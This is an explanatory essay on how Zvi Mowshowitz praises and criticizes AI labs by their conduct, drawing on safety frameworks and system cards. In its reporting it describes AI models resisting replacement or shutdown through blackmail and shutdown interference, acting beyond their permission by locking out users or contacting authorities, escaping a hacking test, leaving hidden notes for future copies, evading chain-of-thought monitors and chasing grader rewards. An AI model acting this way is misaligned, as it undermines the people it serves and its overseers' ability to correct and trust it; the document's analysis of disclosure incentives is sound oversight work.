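# Zvi Mowshowitz's practice of praising and criticizing AI labs by their conduct

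## Who Mowshowitz is and how he judges AI labs

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who covers artificial intelligence in a newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase. Much of his work consists of reading the safety documents that AI companies publish and assessing them point by point. He judges every company by its conduct, praising particular acts he thinks are good and criticizing those he thinks are bad, often in the same post. Some critics instead think the companies' main business is so harmful that their good acts should earn little or no public credit. Writers who depend on the companies for information or invitations, meanwhile, have a reason to criticize them less.

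Mowshowitz has a mathematics degree from Columbia University, played the card game Magic: The Gathering well enough to enter its Hall of Fame in 2007, worked at the trading firm Jane Street and ran a medical research company that closed in 2015. He belongs to the rationalist community, a loose and largely online movement whose members argued about the dangers of advanced AI long before capable chatbots existed, and he is among its pessimists. In Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, a podcast interview from 4 August 2026, the host Nathan Labenz put Mowshowitz's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 70 percent, and Mowshowitz reasoned from that figure in his reply.

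The newsletter usually runs to five posts a week, including one long AI update. Mowshowitz reviews new models separately, sometimes in several posts. In April 2026, Mowshowitz published three posts in three days on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, less than a week after finishing three on Claude Mythos, the model reviewed before it. Mowshowitz used the subtitle of the second Opus post to warn that the model raised concerns about model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that people should respect, and the subtitle of the third to thank Anthropic for making the discussion possible at all.

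### Labs, system cards and safety frameworks

"AI labs" are the companies that develop the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When a lab releases a new model, it publishes a system card, a report on the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is typical. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. The model fell short, in its judgment, of CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in tests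 of hacking ability.

The CB levels are part of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, a published document that sets out which dangerous capabilities trigger which precautions. OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework. Each lab writes its own rules, runs many of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Outsiders have to check those decisions largely against the lab's own account of them, which is why Mowshowitz writes so much about these documents.

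He has described parts of his practice in passing. He told Cognitive Revolution that he uses likes on the social network X "very tactically to positively reinforce other people's actions". He was not discussing labs, but the idea carries over easily enough. In a 2025 review he told readers that he was concentrating on his disagreements and that "mostly I think this document was very good". He then called on the other major labs to publish something similar. None of these remarks gives a rule for judging labs, so a reader has to infer one from his verdicts. Two reviews of OpenAI documents are detailed enough to make that possible.

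### The Preparedness Framework, December 2023

OpenAI released its framework as a beta version in December 2023, weeks after its board fired and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI proposed to score each model as Low, Medium, High or Critical on four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy, the ability to act and survive without human direction. It would not release a model that still scored High after safeguards, or further develop one that still scored Critical.

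Mowshowitz said OpenAI's framework exceeded his expectations, and gave specific reasons. OpenAI promised tests at every doubling of computing power, while Anthropic had promised them only at every fourfold increase. The framework counted a model's worst score as its overall score, so safety in one category could not make up for danger in another. It also set separate limits for releasing a model and for training it further. OpenAI would record how dangerous a model was both before and after safeguards, which he valued partly because someone might steal the unprotected version. The board gained explicit power to overrule management, which gave it options other than firing the chief executive. He also preferred the framework's name to "Responsible Scaling Policy," which he had objected to as inaccurate.

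His most serious objection was that OpenAI had set its thresholds too high. A model would count as Critical for autonomy if it could survive and copity itself in the wild without instructions, escape past prevailing security, or carry out AI research entirely on its own. Mowshowitz considered any one of these an emergency. Stopping only once a model reaches the threshold is too late, because the dangerous system already exists, so he wanted OpenAI to halt as soon as further training could plausibly reach it.

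OpenAI had also allowed safeguards to count in this decision, so a model with Critical abilities could continue training if mitigations lowered its score. Mowshowitz responded by writing "no" five times. He argued that nobody knows whether the training process itself is safe with such a model.

He found other parts too vague to judge. OpenAI had not specified how many people a model must persuade, or of what, to reach a given level, so he graded that category incomplete. He wanted OpenAI to commit to the precautions it wrote that it "might" take. He thought Anthropic took the theft of models more seriously than OpenAI did. He also objected that nobody involved in the decision held a veto, and said he would have required all four groups to approve a risky release. He compared this to the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers could advise against the launch but not prevent it.

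He called the framework a large step in the right direction, provided that OpenAI followed its spirit as well as its letter. He thought both Anthropic and OpenAI had made real commitments that required sacrifices, but that neither lab's document was adequate yet. He rated OpenAI ahead of Anthropic on how often it tested and behind on security, which is hard to explain as a preference for one company.

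### OpenAI's safety philosophy, 2025

The second document, *How We Think About Safety and Alignment*, was more a statement of belief than a policy. It explained what OpenAI expected from AI and why the company approached safety as it did. Mowshowitz replied in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He mainly praised OpenAI's candor and clarity, because it had set out its thinking in enough detail for others to dispute it. He also approved of the five principles it listed, which included layering several safeguards and looking for safety methods that improve as models become more capable.

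He then disputed three assumptions behind them. OpenAI wrote as though AI would remain a "mere tool" that people direct, which Mowshowitz called "Obvious Nonsense" as a long-term outlook. He granted that engineers might build such an AI but doubted that competing companies would keep it that way, because a company gains an advantage by removing humans who no longer contribute to a process. Control could pass to machines step by step, even if every machine did what its owner wanted.

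Another assumption was what he calls "economic normal", a world in which savings keep their value, people keep their basic rights, and air and water stay affordable. OpenAI predicted more change than the world had seen since the 1500s, but Mowshowitz thought even that understated what could happen, because life in the 1500s was economically normal in his sense and the coming world might not be.

The last assumption, which OpenAI stated openly, was that progress would be continuous. This assumption supports OpenAI's policy of releasing models one after another and learning from each. Mowshowitz replied that several past models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, looked like plausible jumps. He feared a jump at which safety methods would stop working just as their failure became far more dangerous. He thought the two were likely to happen together because greater capability can cause both.

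Mowshowitz supported gradual release under the conditions of the time. But he thought OpenAI's reasons for it were primarily commercial, and that its business interest coincided with safety almost by chance. So he was willing to approve of an act while doubting the motive. He also thought the stacked safeguards were a good idea, but that a model able to defeat one layer could probably defeat the others, so four layers might be worth one extra chance.

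Mowshowitz called OpenAI's document very good. He also wrote that a plan is not serious unless it deals seriously with the pressure to hand over control, and by his own account OpenAI's did not. These judgments are compatible only because they are about different things. He thought the document explained well how OpenAI reasons from its premises but fell far short as preparation for AI much more capable than people, so quoting only the compliment would misrepresent his view.

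### Ranking the labs, August 2026

Labenz interviewed Mowshowitz on Cognitive Revolution shortly after an OpenAI model broke out of a test of its hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Mowshowitz said that OpenAI does not act as responsibly as Anthropic, and that Anthropic does not act as responsibly as the minimum he would accept. (The automatic transcript has "irresponsibly" for the second comparison, but only "as responsibly" makes sense there.) He put the safety cultures of Meta and xAI well below those of OpenAI and Google.

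Anthropic, the best lab on his list, therefore fails his test. When Mowshowitz praises it, he may mean that it did better than its competitors, better than he expected, or better than it would have done by taking the easier course, but he does not mean that it is safe enough. In the same interview, he credited Anthropic with investing far more than others in the character of its models and said the investment had helped it commercially. He also said that its Claude models had not done especially well, and that no lab had invested nearly enough.

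Mowshowitz gave OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, the benefit of the doubt despite the low ranking. Labenz asked why Altman had not signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in which lab employees supported a slower pace of development. Mowshowitz thought the decision was reasonable and probably helpful, because many people already dismissed AI companies' warnings as marketing, and Altman's signature would have given them another excuse.

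### Two verdicts from November 2026

Within ten days in November 2026, both leading labs had to say whether a new model's ability to speed up AI research had crossed a threshold in their own frameworks. Anthropic's model came in two versions, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model, and that Fable has stronger safeguards that allow Anthropic to offer it to everyone.

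In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the CB-2 threshold, and tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment remained low. He thought such decisions came down to "vibes", though usually good ones, and he wanted Anthropic to say what test result would have changed its mind. He rejected its decision that the model had not triggered another threshold, Autonomy Threat Model 2, under a heading that began "We Are Being Gaslit Here". He started from an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3.

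OpenAI, by contrast, announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement, the first model it had publicly released at that level. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote, "Kudos to OpenAI for admitting this rather than dodging." He then said he did not expect OpenAI's added precautions to be enough if it mattered most. OpenAI had also reported that in some tests Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the working text a model produces before it answers. Mowshowitz could see no plan to fix this.

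The two labs' thresholds differ, so the two reviews are an imperfect test of his fairness. But he rebuked the lab he ranks higher and complimented the one he ranks lower, as one would expect from someone judging by conduct rather than from a partisan of Anthropic. The compliment also didn't stop him from criticizing the model. Six days later, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) described Astra as highly intelligent, very unwise and inclined to pursue whatever an automated grader would reward, even when the user wanted something else, and wrote that it seemed "pretty misaligned to me".

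## The incentive argument for praise as well as blame

Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for admitting that Astra had crossed a danger threshold. The news was bad, but a lab that gets only blame for publishing bad news has a reason to stop publishing it. Mowshowitz had made the general argument years earlier in *Asymmetric Justice* (2019), an essay on how people ordinarily think about justice. Established users of LessWrong, the rationalist community's main forum, ranked it eighth among the 116 posts they considered in the site's *2019 Review*.

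### Three ways to keep score

Mowshowitz started from Jai Dhyani's 2015 essay *The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics*, which he calls required reading. The essay describes a common habit of blaming people for any problem they touch. Its title is a joke about quantum mechanics, where on one interpretation observing a particle changes it. In the ethical version, anyone who notices a problem becomes responsible for it, even if they make it slightly better, and anyone who also profits looks like a monster.

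One of Dhyani's examples is a 2012 marketing stunt in which BBH Labs gave Wi-Fi hotspots to 13 homeless volunteers in Austin, Texas, and paid them $20 a day plus any donations they collected from festival visitors. Commentators denounced the company, though almost everyone else had done nothing for Austin's homeless people that day and was not criticized for it. New York officials drew similar criticism in 2010 for tracking homeless applicants who had not won a place in an assistance program. The program was already helping as many people as it could, but calling the others a "control group" made the city look guilty of neglecting them.

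The comparison with AI labs is imperfect because BBH Labs did not cause homelessness, whereas a lab that reports a fault in its model also built the model. Critics can reasonably blame the lab for building it. They make the mistake Dhyani describes only if they blame that lab more than a competitor that built a similar model and never looked for faults.

Like Dhyani, Mowshowitz rejects the Copenhagen habit, but he thinks most people act on it without saying so. He noticed a related pattern when an acquaintance defined justice as appropriate punishment for people who did something bad. Mowshowitz asked whether it would also be unjust to leave someone unrewarded for saving a life. His essay then compares three ways of awarding points.

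Under the asymmetric system, bad acts earn penalties and good acts earn nothing. Anyone who does a lot will eventually make a mistake, however good their intentions, while someone who does nothing keeps a perfect record. Mowshowitz concluded that the system in effect penalizes action itself, and that any person or company that acts often enough will be condemned under it.

The symmetric system adds points for good acts and subtracts them for bad ones. Justice then means rewarding people with positive totals and punishing those with negative totals.

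He took the remaining system from *The Good Place*, a television comedy about the afterlife. In the show, good acts earn points only if the motive was good, but bad acts lose points whatever the motive. A character who holds doors open to collect points gets none. An ordinary shopper loses twelve points for buying a tomato because the company that sold it mistreats its workers. Nobody has earned enough points to enter heaven for centuries. Mowshowitz objected that such a system ignores benefits the person responsible did not intend. He later approved of OpenAI's gradual releases, though he thought it made them for commercial reasons, which is consistent with that objection.

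### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a lab can publish a safety test that is worth +3 to the public but loses the lab 1 point by revealing a fault in its model. If the lab says nothing, it scores 0. The fault exists either way, but people cannot blame a lab for a fault they never hear about. In the Good Place system, suppose people accept the lab's motives as good and rewards begin at 10 points.

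| System | Publish | Stay silent | Better choice for the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | −1 | 0 | Silence |
| Symmetric | +2 | 0 | Publishing |
| Good Place, pass mark of 10 | +2, no reward | 0, no reward | Neither |

A lab gains from publishing only under the symmetric system. The Good Place system gets worse if people suspect the lab published the test for good publicity, because they then cancel the 3 points and keep the penalty. The lab ends up at −1, as it would under the asymmetric system.

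The symmetric system also has a weakness, because small good acts can offset a large harm. If building the model counted as −50, a lab that published 26 tests like this one would earn 52 points, finish at +2 and qualify for a reward. That might be acceptable if points measured real benefits exactly, but people award them by impression, and a company can produce reassuring documents much more easily than it can repair a catastrophe. Criminal courts do not allow such trades, and a surgeon who murders a patient is guilty even if he has saved a hundred others.

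One answer is to judge each act separately instead of adding up the points. A lab's incentive to publish comes from the difference between publishing and staying silent, which is 2 points whatever else the lab has done. If it has already done 50 points of harm, publishing one test moves it from −50 to −48, and an observer can credit it for the 2 points while still condemning it for the 50. Mowshowitz's reviews mostly work this way. People who think that nothing short of stopping deserves credit would withhold even the 2 points.

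### The Claude Opus 4 disclosure

Anthropic faced much the same choice as the lab in the example when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. In his review, *Claude 4 You* (2025), Mowshowitz put the system card at 123 pages, almost all about safety testing. Anthropic had included a detailed alignment assessment for the first time, in addition to the tests it ran under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Most of the trouble that followed came from the alignment assessment.

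In one group of tests, the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. It could read emails implying that the company was about to replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Its instructions were to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84 percent of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing the model's values, and more often when they implied that the values differed.

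Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred milder methods, such as emailing pleas to managers. Anthropic reported that such extreme behavior was rare and hard to produce in the finished model, but more common than in earlier models.

Another finding caused more anger. If a user seemed to be doing something seriously wrong, and the model had command-line access and an instruction such as "take initiative", it would frequently act without asking. It might lock the user out of a system, or email journalists and the police. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, described this in a long thread on X. He wrote in one post that the model would contact the press and regulators if it thought someone was doing something "egregiously immoral". That post didn't mention the unusual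 instructions and tools involved, and people shared it without the rest of the thread, where Bowman had just warned about them. He replaced it with a fuller version and explained that the behavior was not a feature and could not occur in normal use.

By then the post had spread. Austen Allred, a technology entrepreneur, asked whether Anthropic's staff had lost their minds, in a post that got 1.1 million views before he deleted it. Another account got 1.2 million views for a post announcing a "dystopian" Claude, and claimed that Anthropic had planned the whole thing. One critic wanted the company shut down, and another said that Bowman would have lost his job at any company the critic ran. Rathi (2026), in *Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics*, observes that people punish those who act and also reward those who criticize them, and an audience of more than a million is a considerable reward.

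One user who gave up on Anthropic conceded that OpenAI and every other lab might have the same problem, but said, "I only KNOW about Anthropic". The user's choice is an example of the asymmetric system, because it favored labs that had reported nothing over the one that had reported something.

Other labs' models were at least similar. Allred had predicted that it would take a great deal of work to make an OpenAI model behave this way. A developer known as Theo managed it with OpenAI's o4-mini in 15 minutes, then did the same with xAI's Grok 3 mini. The journalist Kelsey Piper got o3, another OpenAI model, to do it at the same point in the scenario as Opus 4. Palisade Research, which tests models for dangerous behavior, also found that o3 often interfered with its own shutdown, even when explicitly told to allow it. None of these quick experiments measured how often rival models would misbehave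 under Anthropic's exact conditions, so they give no figure to compare with the 84 percent. But they do show that competitors shared the problem for which Anthropic took most of the blame.

### Mowshowitz's defense and his criticisms

Mowshowitz criticized the backlash, though he also called Bowman's original wording terrible. "We need to reward people who give us nice things," he wrote, or they will stop. He thought Anthropic was far ahead of the other labs in disclosure, and that people were attacking it for doing the right thing.

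Mowshowitz applied the same reasoning to a mistake. Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally left out a set of training data, the only one at that stage that included harmful system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). Early versions of Opus 4 would help plan terrorist attacks if the system prompt told them to. Anthropic restored the data and made other changes, after which it considered the problem largely solved. Mowshowitz weighed the error against the testing that caught it and the decision to make it public, and said that on balance he trusted Anthropic more.

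He also praised Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, a stricter set of protections against weapons misuse and theft of the model. In a trial of tasks involved in acquiring a biological weapon, participants with Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, while those without it averaged 25 percent. Anthropic applied the protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for them. Mowshowitz thought any sane risk manager would treat uncertainty that way.

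But nine days earlier Anthropic had weakened the ASL-3 security rules. Its defenses no longer had to stop an employee with access to the systems that process a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Anthropic called this a minor change. Mowshowitz thought it was unjustified because it could exempt far more employees than a company can safely trust. He also objected to the timing, which made it look as though Anthropic had lowered its own standard when it was about to miss it. He still preferred a published policy with a record of its changes to no policy.

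His other main complaint concerned Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests models for deception. Apollo had found that an early version of Opus 4 tried to write self-propagating computer worms and left hidden notes for future copies of itself, and it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version even internally. Mowshowitz saw no sign that Apollo had been able to test the final model. He thought Anthropic should have let it test again, because Anthropic's own belief that it had fixed the problem was a poor substitute for a second examination by Apollo.

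Some bad news also has advertising value. Mowshowitz pointed out that a test for dangerous capabilities is still a test of capabilities, so a lab that reports a danger is also telling customers that its model is powerful. Jan Leike of Anthropic wrote that his favorite thing about Claude 4 was that it was strong enough to need extra safeguards. A lab needs less encouragement to publish that sort of result. The blackmail finding seems less useful as advertising, so it is a better candidate for credit.

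### Yudkowsky's rule

Mowshowitz quoted a defense of the disclosure by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who believes that superintelligent AI would kill everyone and who seldom defends any lab. Yudkowsky's rule is that nobody should attack a company for voluntarily raising an alarm. He argued that people respond to rewards and punishments much as AI models do in training, so critics should consider what behavior their anger will encourage. Anger could not get Anthropic to build a model without these tendencies, because nobody knows how, but it could lead the company to suppress the visible signs or stop reporting them.

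The rule still allows plenty of criticism. Yudkowsky suggested attacking OpenAI for either failing to find the same behavior or failing to report it, since that would push OpenAI to look harder. He also suggested taking the results to lawmakers and demanding government-appointed testers whose reports the companies could not suppress. People could then freely criticize a lab for what those testers found. He thought it entirely fair to attack Anthropic for training a more powerful model and profiting from the race, because Anthropic could not hide those things without closing down. But he asked people not to use its disclosures to argue for restricting Anthropic in particular, when the danger came from every developer.

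Yudkowsky offered an amnesty, which is less than Mowshowitz's praise. He attributed the disclosure to Bowman's kindness and to management's limited wish to look "a little less evil" when that required little sacrifice. In the worked example, an amnesty raises the score for publishing from −1 to 0, the same as the score for silence. Blaming labs that hide their faults breaks the tie in favor of publishing. If outsiders have an even chance of discovering a hidden fault, and the penalty for hiding it is 3 points, silence scores −1.5 on average, while publishing still scores 0.

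That calculation depends on people like Theo and the researchers at Palisade, who can test a rival's model themselves. Praise can encourage a lab to publish even a fault that nobody outside could have found, but the people praising it then have to trust the lab's account of it.

The amnesty also does not cover whatever a lab does next. Releasing a model is a separate act from reporting its faults, even when a company does both on the same day. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade wrote that people could fairly argue that Anthropic should not have released Opus 4 while the behavior might still occur in real-world use. They could not fairly accuse it of hiding the behavior, which it had described in its own system card.

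### Disclosure after the backlash

In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (2025), the Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman worried that other companies would see Anthropic's treatment and publish less. Some were already publishing little. Google had released the system card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. The backlash did not cause either decision, since both came before it, but they show how easily a lab could avoid the kind of attention Anthropic received. When Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind praised Anthropic's openness as useful to researchers at other labs, someone asked, "Then why don't you do it?"

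Anthropic, at least, kept publishing such results. In August 2025, its *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 again included an alignment audit, along with tests for "agentic misalignment", the category of behavior that includes the blackmail. This is evidence against any strong version of the prediction, in which one week of criticism is enough to make a lab stop publishing. It is weaker evidence against the weaker version, because Anthropic had prominent defenders as well as critics, and nobody can tell what other labs would have published if its reception had been kinder.

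### Credit below the pass mark

In May 2025, some of Mowshowitz's readers thought he was giving OpenAI too little credit. OpenAI had announced that its nonprofit would keep control of the company, and he had responded with a critical post. One reader asked whether giving OpenAI a grade so far below passing might persuade it to stop trying to please safety advocates at all. The reader suggested more "positivity-in-response-to-improvement", alongside honest and specific criticism.

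This is the pass-mark problem from the Good Place system. A company that improves from 2 points to 6 has little reason to try for 7 if it hears only that it needed 10.

Another reader agreed about the positivity but distrusted the reasoning. The reader wrote that it is very hard to predict how a remark will affect a company, and that choosing words for their effect instead of their truth is "gross". The reader wanted Mowshowitz to keep saying that all the labs were doing badly, because he believed it. As an example of deserved praise, the reader quoted the blog Astral Codex Ten, which had complimented Altman on designing a nonprofit structure good enough to defeat his own later attempt to escape it.

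Mowshowitz could satisfy both readers by clearly crediting the improvement without changing the grade. He had done this in 2023 with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which he called a large step in the right direction but still considered inadequate.

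## The case for opposing the labs outright

Some people who share Mowshowitz's fears about AI think the labs deserve little or no public credit. They regard building more capable models as the main harm. They think a candid system card matters little when the business should not exist, and that praising the card misleads people about the business. They also think praise helps labs hire researchers who worry about AI and makes regulation seem less urgent.

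### Why the most careful lab attracts so much criticism

These critics write mainly about Anthropic, which has the best reputation for safety. One of them argues that its founders had already sped up AI before they started the company. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao, he wanted OpenAI to scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. He proposed training GPT-3 on ten thousand advanced chips, when researchers considered a few dozen a large number. Some colleagues preferred a more gradual approach. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, and competitors noticed.

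Amodei's circle expected someone else to build such models anyway, and hoped that a careful group with a lead could use the extra time for safety work. Some also worried about a "hardware overhang", in which AI research pauses while chips improve, and a later developer then uses all the new computing power at once.

The critic disputes each reason. Google had invented the design behind these models, but its executives did not invest heavily until ChatGPT alarmed them. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 quickly, so the lead gave little extra time for safety work. And a company that buys more chips encourages manufacturers to make more. The critic guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Nobody can check that figure, and the critic admits to leaving out good things Anthropic has done. But to someone who thinks the world badly needs time to prepare, losing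 even one year would matter more than many good system cards.

The critic also thinks a good reputation makes a lab harder to oppose. If people openly indifferent to safety had scaled up these models, "we could at least know where we stand". Instead, safety-minded donors and investors backed DeepMind, then OpenAI as an alternative to DeepMind, then Anthropic as an alternative to OpenAI, and ended up with three labs racing each other. The critic rejects rankings like Mowshowitz's because a lab that is less reckless than its rivals is still reckless.

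Another critic believes Anthropic does more damage than OpenAI, calling Anthropic "the company most effectively incentivizing people who care about existential risk to sell out". A third estimated that a dollar spent by Anthropic does about 75% as much harm as a dollar spent by an average lab, because an AI under Anthropic's control would be a bit less likely to kill everyone.

Those numbers are guesses, but they show how even accurate praise could backfire. If praise moves a dollar from an average lab to Anthropic, the world is 25 units better off. If it attracts a dollar that would otherwise have gone to something harmless, the world is 75 units worse off. Praise therefore does net harm once it attracts more than one new dollar for every three it diverts from competitors. The same arithmetic applies to researchers.

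Some evidence suggests that safety promises help AI labs hire. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, claimed in 2026 that Anthropic had used its promises to recruit worried people, dismiss critics and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to legislate. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed in reply that the promises had played some role in recruitment, and said that talk of not pushing the frontier had played a bigger one. Mowshowitz quoted the exchange in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

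He questioned the claim about regulation, because the company had hoped that voluntary rules would later become law. Anthropic (2026) points out that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require safety frameworks like its own. But campaigners for a halt had complained that Amodei used the Responsible Scaling Policy to make their position look extreme, and that many people endorsed the policy more loudly than they voiced their private belief that all such work should stop. The policy may have made it easier to pass modest laws but harder to pass strict ones.

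### No credit, or less of it

Critics disagree about how much credit to withhold. One compiled a long list of Anthropic's broken or misleading assurances and concluded that the company was untrustworthy and would remain so unless its governance changed. The critic asked Anthropic's staff to consider giving up work on more capable models, or to press for stronger governance. On this view, a single good act changes little because the judgment is about the whole company.

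A commenter objected that "untrustworthy" means little unless the writer says compared with whom. The commenter thought a good critic names a standard and measures conduct against it, which is close to what Mowshowitz does. The author replied that a system with many parts can still deserve a simple description. That is a fair answer for someone deciding whether to accept a job or rely on a promise, since those decisions are mostly yes or no, but it is less useful for telling a lab which of two policies to adopt.

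Others want to give credit sparingly. One essayist called Mowshowitz's response to an article by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, "balanced but unnecessarily praiseful". The essayist would encourage transparency "without overstated praise" and save goodwill for acts that are hard to explain unless a lab is sincere, rather than for essays or promises to improve. A lab could, for example, publicly and consistently support an American bill for a conditional pause, or give up its right to approve what outside testers publish. The essayist put the chance that any leading lab would do the first within a year at 1 percent, and the second at 10 percent.

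This critic and Mowshowitz are partly measuring different things. A sacrifice is good evidence of a lab's motives, but an act that requires little sacrifice can still be useful, whatever the motive. A lab that publishes a worrying test result may give up very little, but people still learn about the danger. The essayist also conceded that pressure could make labs less open, especially if it fell mainly on the more open ones.

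A critic of a lab's whole strategy can still credit the lab with a specific benefit. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) called that strategy "deeply flawed" but thought Anthropic had probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

### Whether to work at a lab

Mowshowitz agrees with the outright opponents about much of the labs' work. In a 2024 interview, he said that the people directly advancing the most capable models, perhaps a few thousand at most, were doing a bad thing, though he did not call them bad people. He thought it "indefensible and insane" for anyone who shared his view of the danger to do this work at OpenAI or DeepMind for career prospects or influence, and he expected the job to change them more than they changed the company. Career advisers at 80,000 Hours considered joining a lab a complicated question.

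He made an exception for safety research if the applicant had checked that the work was legitimate and would not end up making models more capable. He also thought a person could reasonably consider a job at Anthropic if they first investigated it independently and were willing to quit as soon as the company asked them to do something harmful.

Mowshowitz called himself a moderate on this question and said that refusing to have anything to do with the labs was highly reasonable. He had not joined the campaign group PauseAI, but he was glad it existed. "Someone should be picketing with signs sometimes," he said. He therefore sees outright opposition as useful work for some people, though he thinks most should do something else.

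People who refuse any contact with the labs reject even Mowshowitz's exception for safety research. A safety researcher may make a dangerous model somewhat less dangerous, but may also make the model easier to sell and the lab easier to trust.

### The promise to pause, February 2026

The case for praise depends largely on whether labs respond to public judgment and whether the conduct people praise lasts. Three decisions Anthropic made in 2026 provide some evidence, but little about labs with less of a reputation to protect.

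The first concerned its Responsible Scaling Policy. As GovAI, a policy research institute, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The company now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes safety goals it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

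Anthropic's stated reasons were that it had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement quoted by Firstpost.

Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the promise in practice. He still thought the company had broken promises people had relied on, and that its honesty about this did not excuse it from the consequences. From now on, he wrote, "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". He also objected when employees kept using the word "committed". In a second post with the same title, he assessed the new policy on its merits and found that its basic principle was flexibility.

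The old policy had always allowed revisions, and it had an exception if a competitor reached a dangerous level first without equivalent safeguards. But employees had encouraged people to treat it as binding. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said they had told him so more than a dozen times. Thomas admitted that the way he and others had talked about the policy showed "pretty poor judgement".

This case supports the opponents. In 2023, Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with real commitments that required sacrifices, but the most important one did not last. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had never believed in the policy, could recall only one person at an AI company who had kept a promise to do something safe and expensive. The stricter protections Anthropic introduced in 2025 did last, but the company itself described their cost as reasonable.

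No evidence shows that praise or criticism in 2026 caused the revision. Thomas said that many Anthropic employees could see early discussions of a similar policy by January 2025. Blame may have had a more indirect effect. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who argued for the change, complained that people treated these policies as hard commitments, and Mowshowitz read this as one of Karnofsky's reasons for getting rid of them. Mowshowitz replied that public anger at a broken promise was supposed to be what enforced it. But a lab can avoid this anger by making no promises, much as it can avoid blame for a fault by not reporting it.

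An observer could also easily mistake the timing of later revisions for evidence of influence. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates version 3.1 to 2 April, one day after Mowshowitz's first post, but a large company is unlikely to have rewritten its policy overnight in response to a newsletter.

### Hidden limits on Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. When a user asked about certain topics in biology or hacking, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. If a user asked for help building advanced AI models, Fable would answer, but Anthropic would secretly make the answer less useful, for example by altering the user's prompt or the model's internal workings. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

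Anthropic disclosed the practice in the 319-page system card. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) points out that the launch announcement listed the other restrictions and said users would be told whenever one applied, but left this one out. Its author worried that safety researchers could no longer tell whether a poor answer came from a mistake or a restriction.

Goldman (2026) described the fierce reaction to the policy in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own AI research while hampering everyone else's.

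By the day after the release, Anthropic had apologized and said it would make the limits visible. Its fuller statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), explained that it had hidden them because people can probe a visible restriction for ways around it, so a visible restriction has to cover more harmless requests than a hidden one. Anthropic now called hiding the limits "the wrong tradeoff" and accepted that more harmless requests would trigger the visible version.

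In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz called the hidden limits a "no good, very bad move" and said Anthropic should have known they were unacceptable. Anthropic reversed them quickly and didn't try to defend the mistake publicly, which he called "A+ work", but he gave its explanation a B−. He thought Anthropic had every right to stop competitors from using Fable to build rival models if it did so openly.

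Criticism almost certainly worked here. Anthropic had deliberately chosen the hidden version, then abandoned it within two days of a huge outcry, and no other event explains the change. The company could also fix what people were angry about, since making a restriction visible was an ordinary product decision, whereas nobody knew how to remove the tendencies that caused the Opus 4 backlash.

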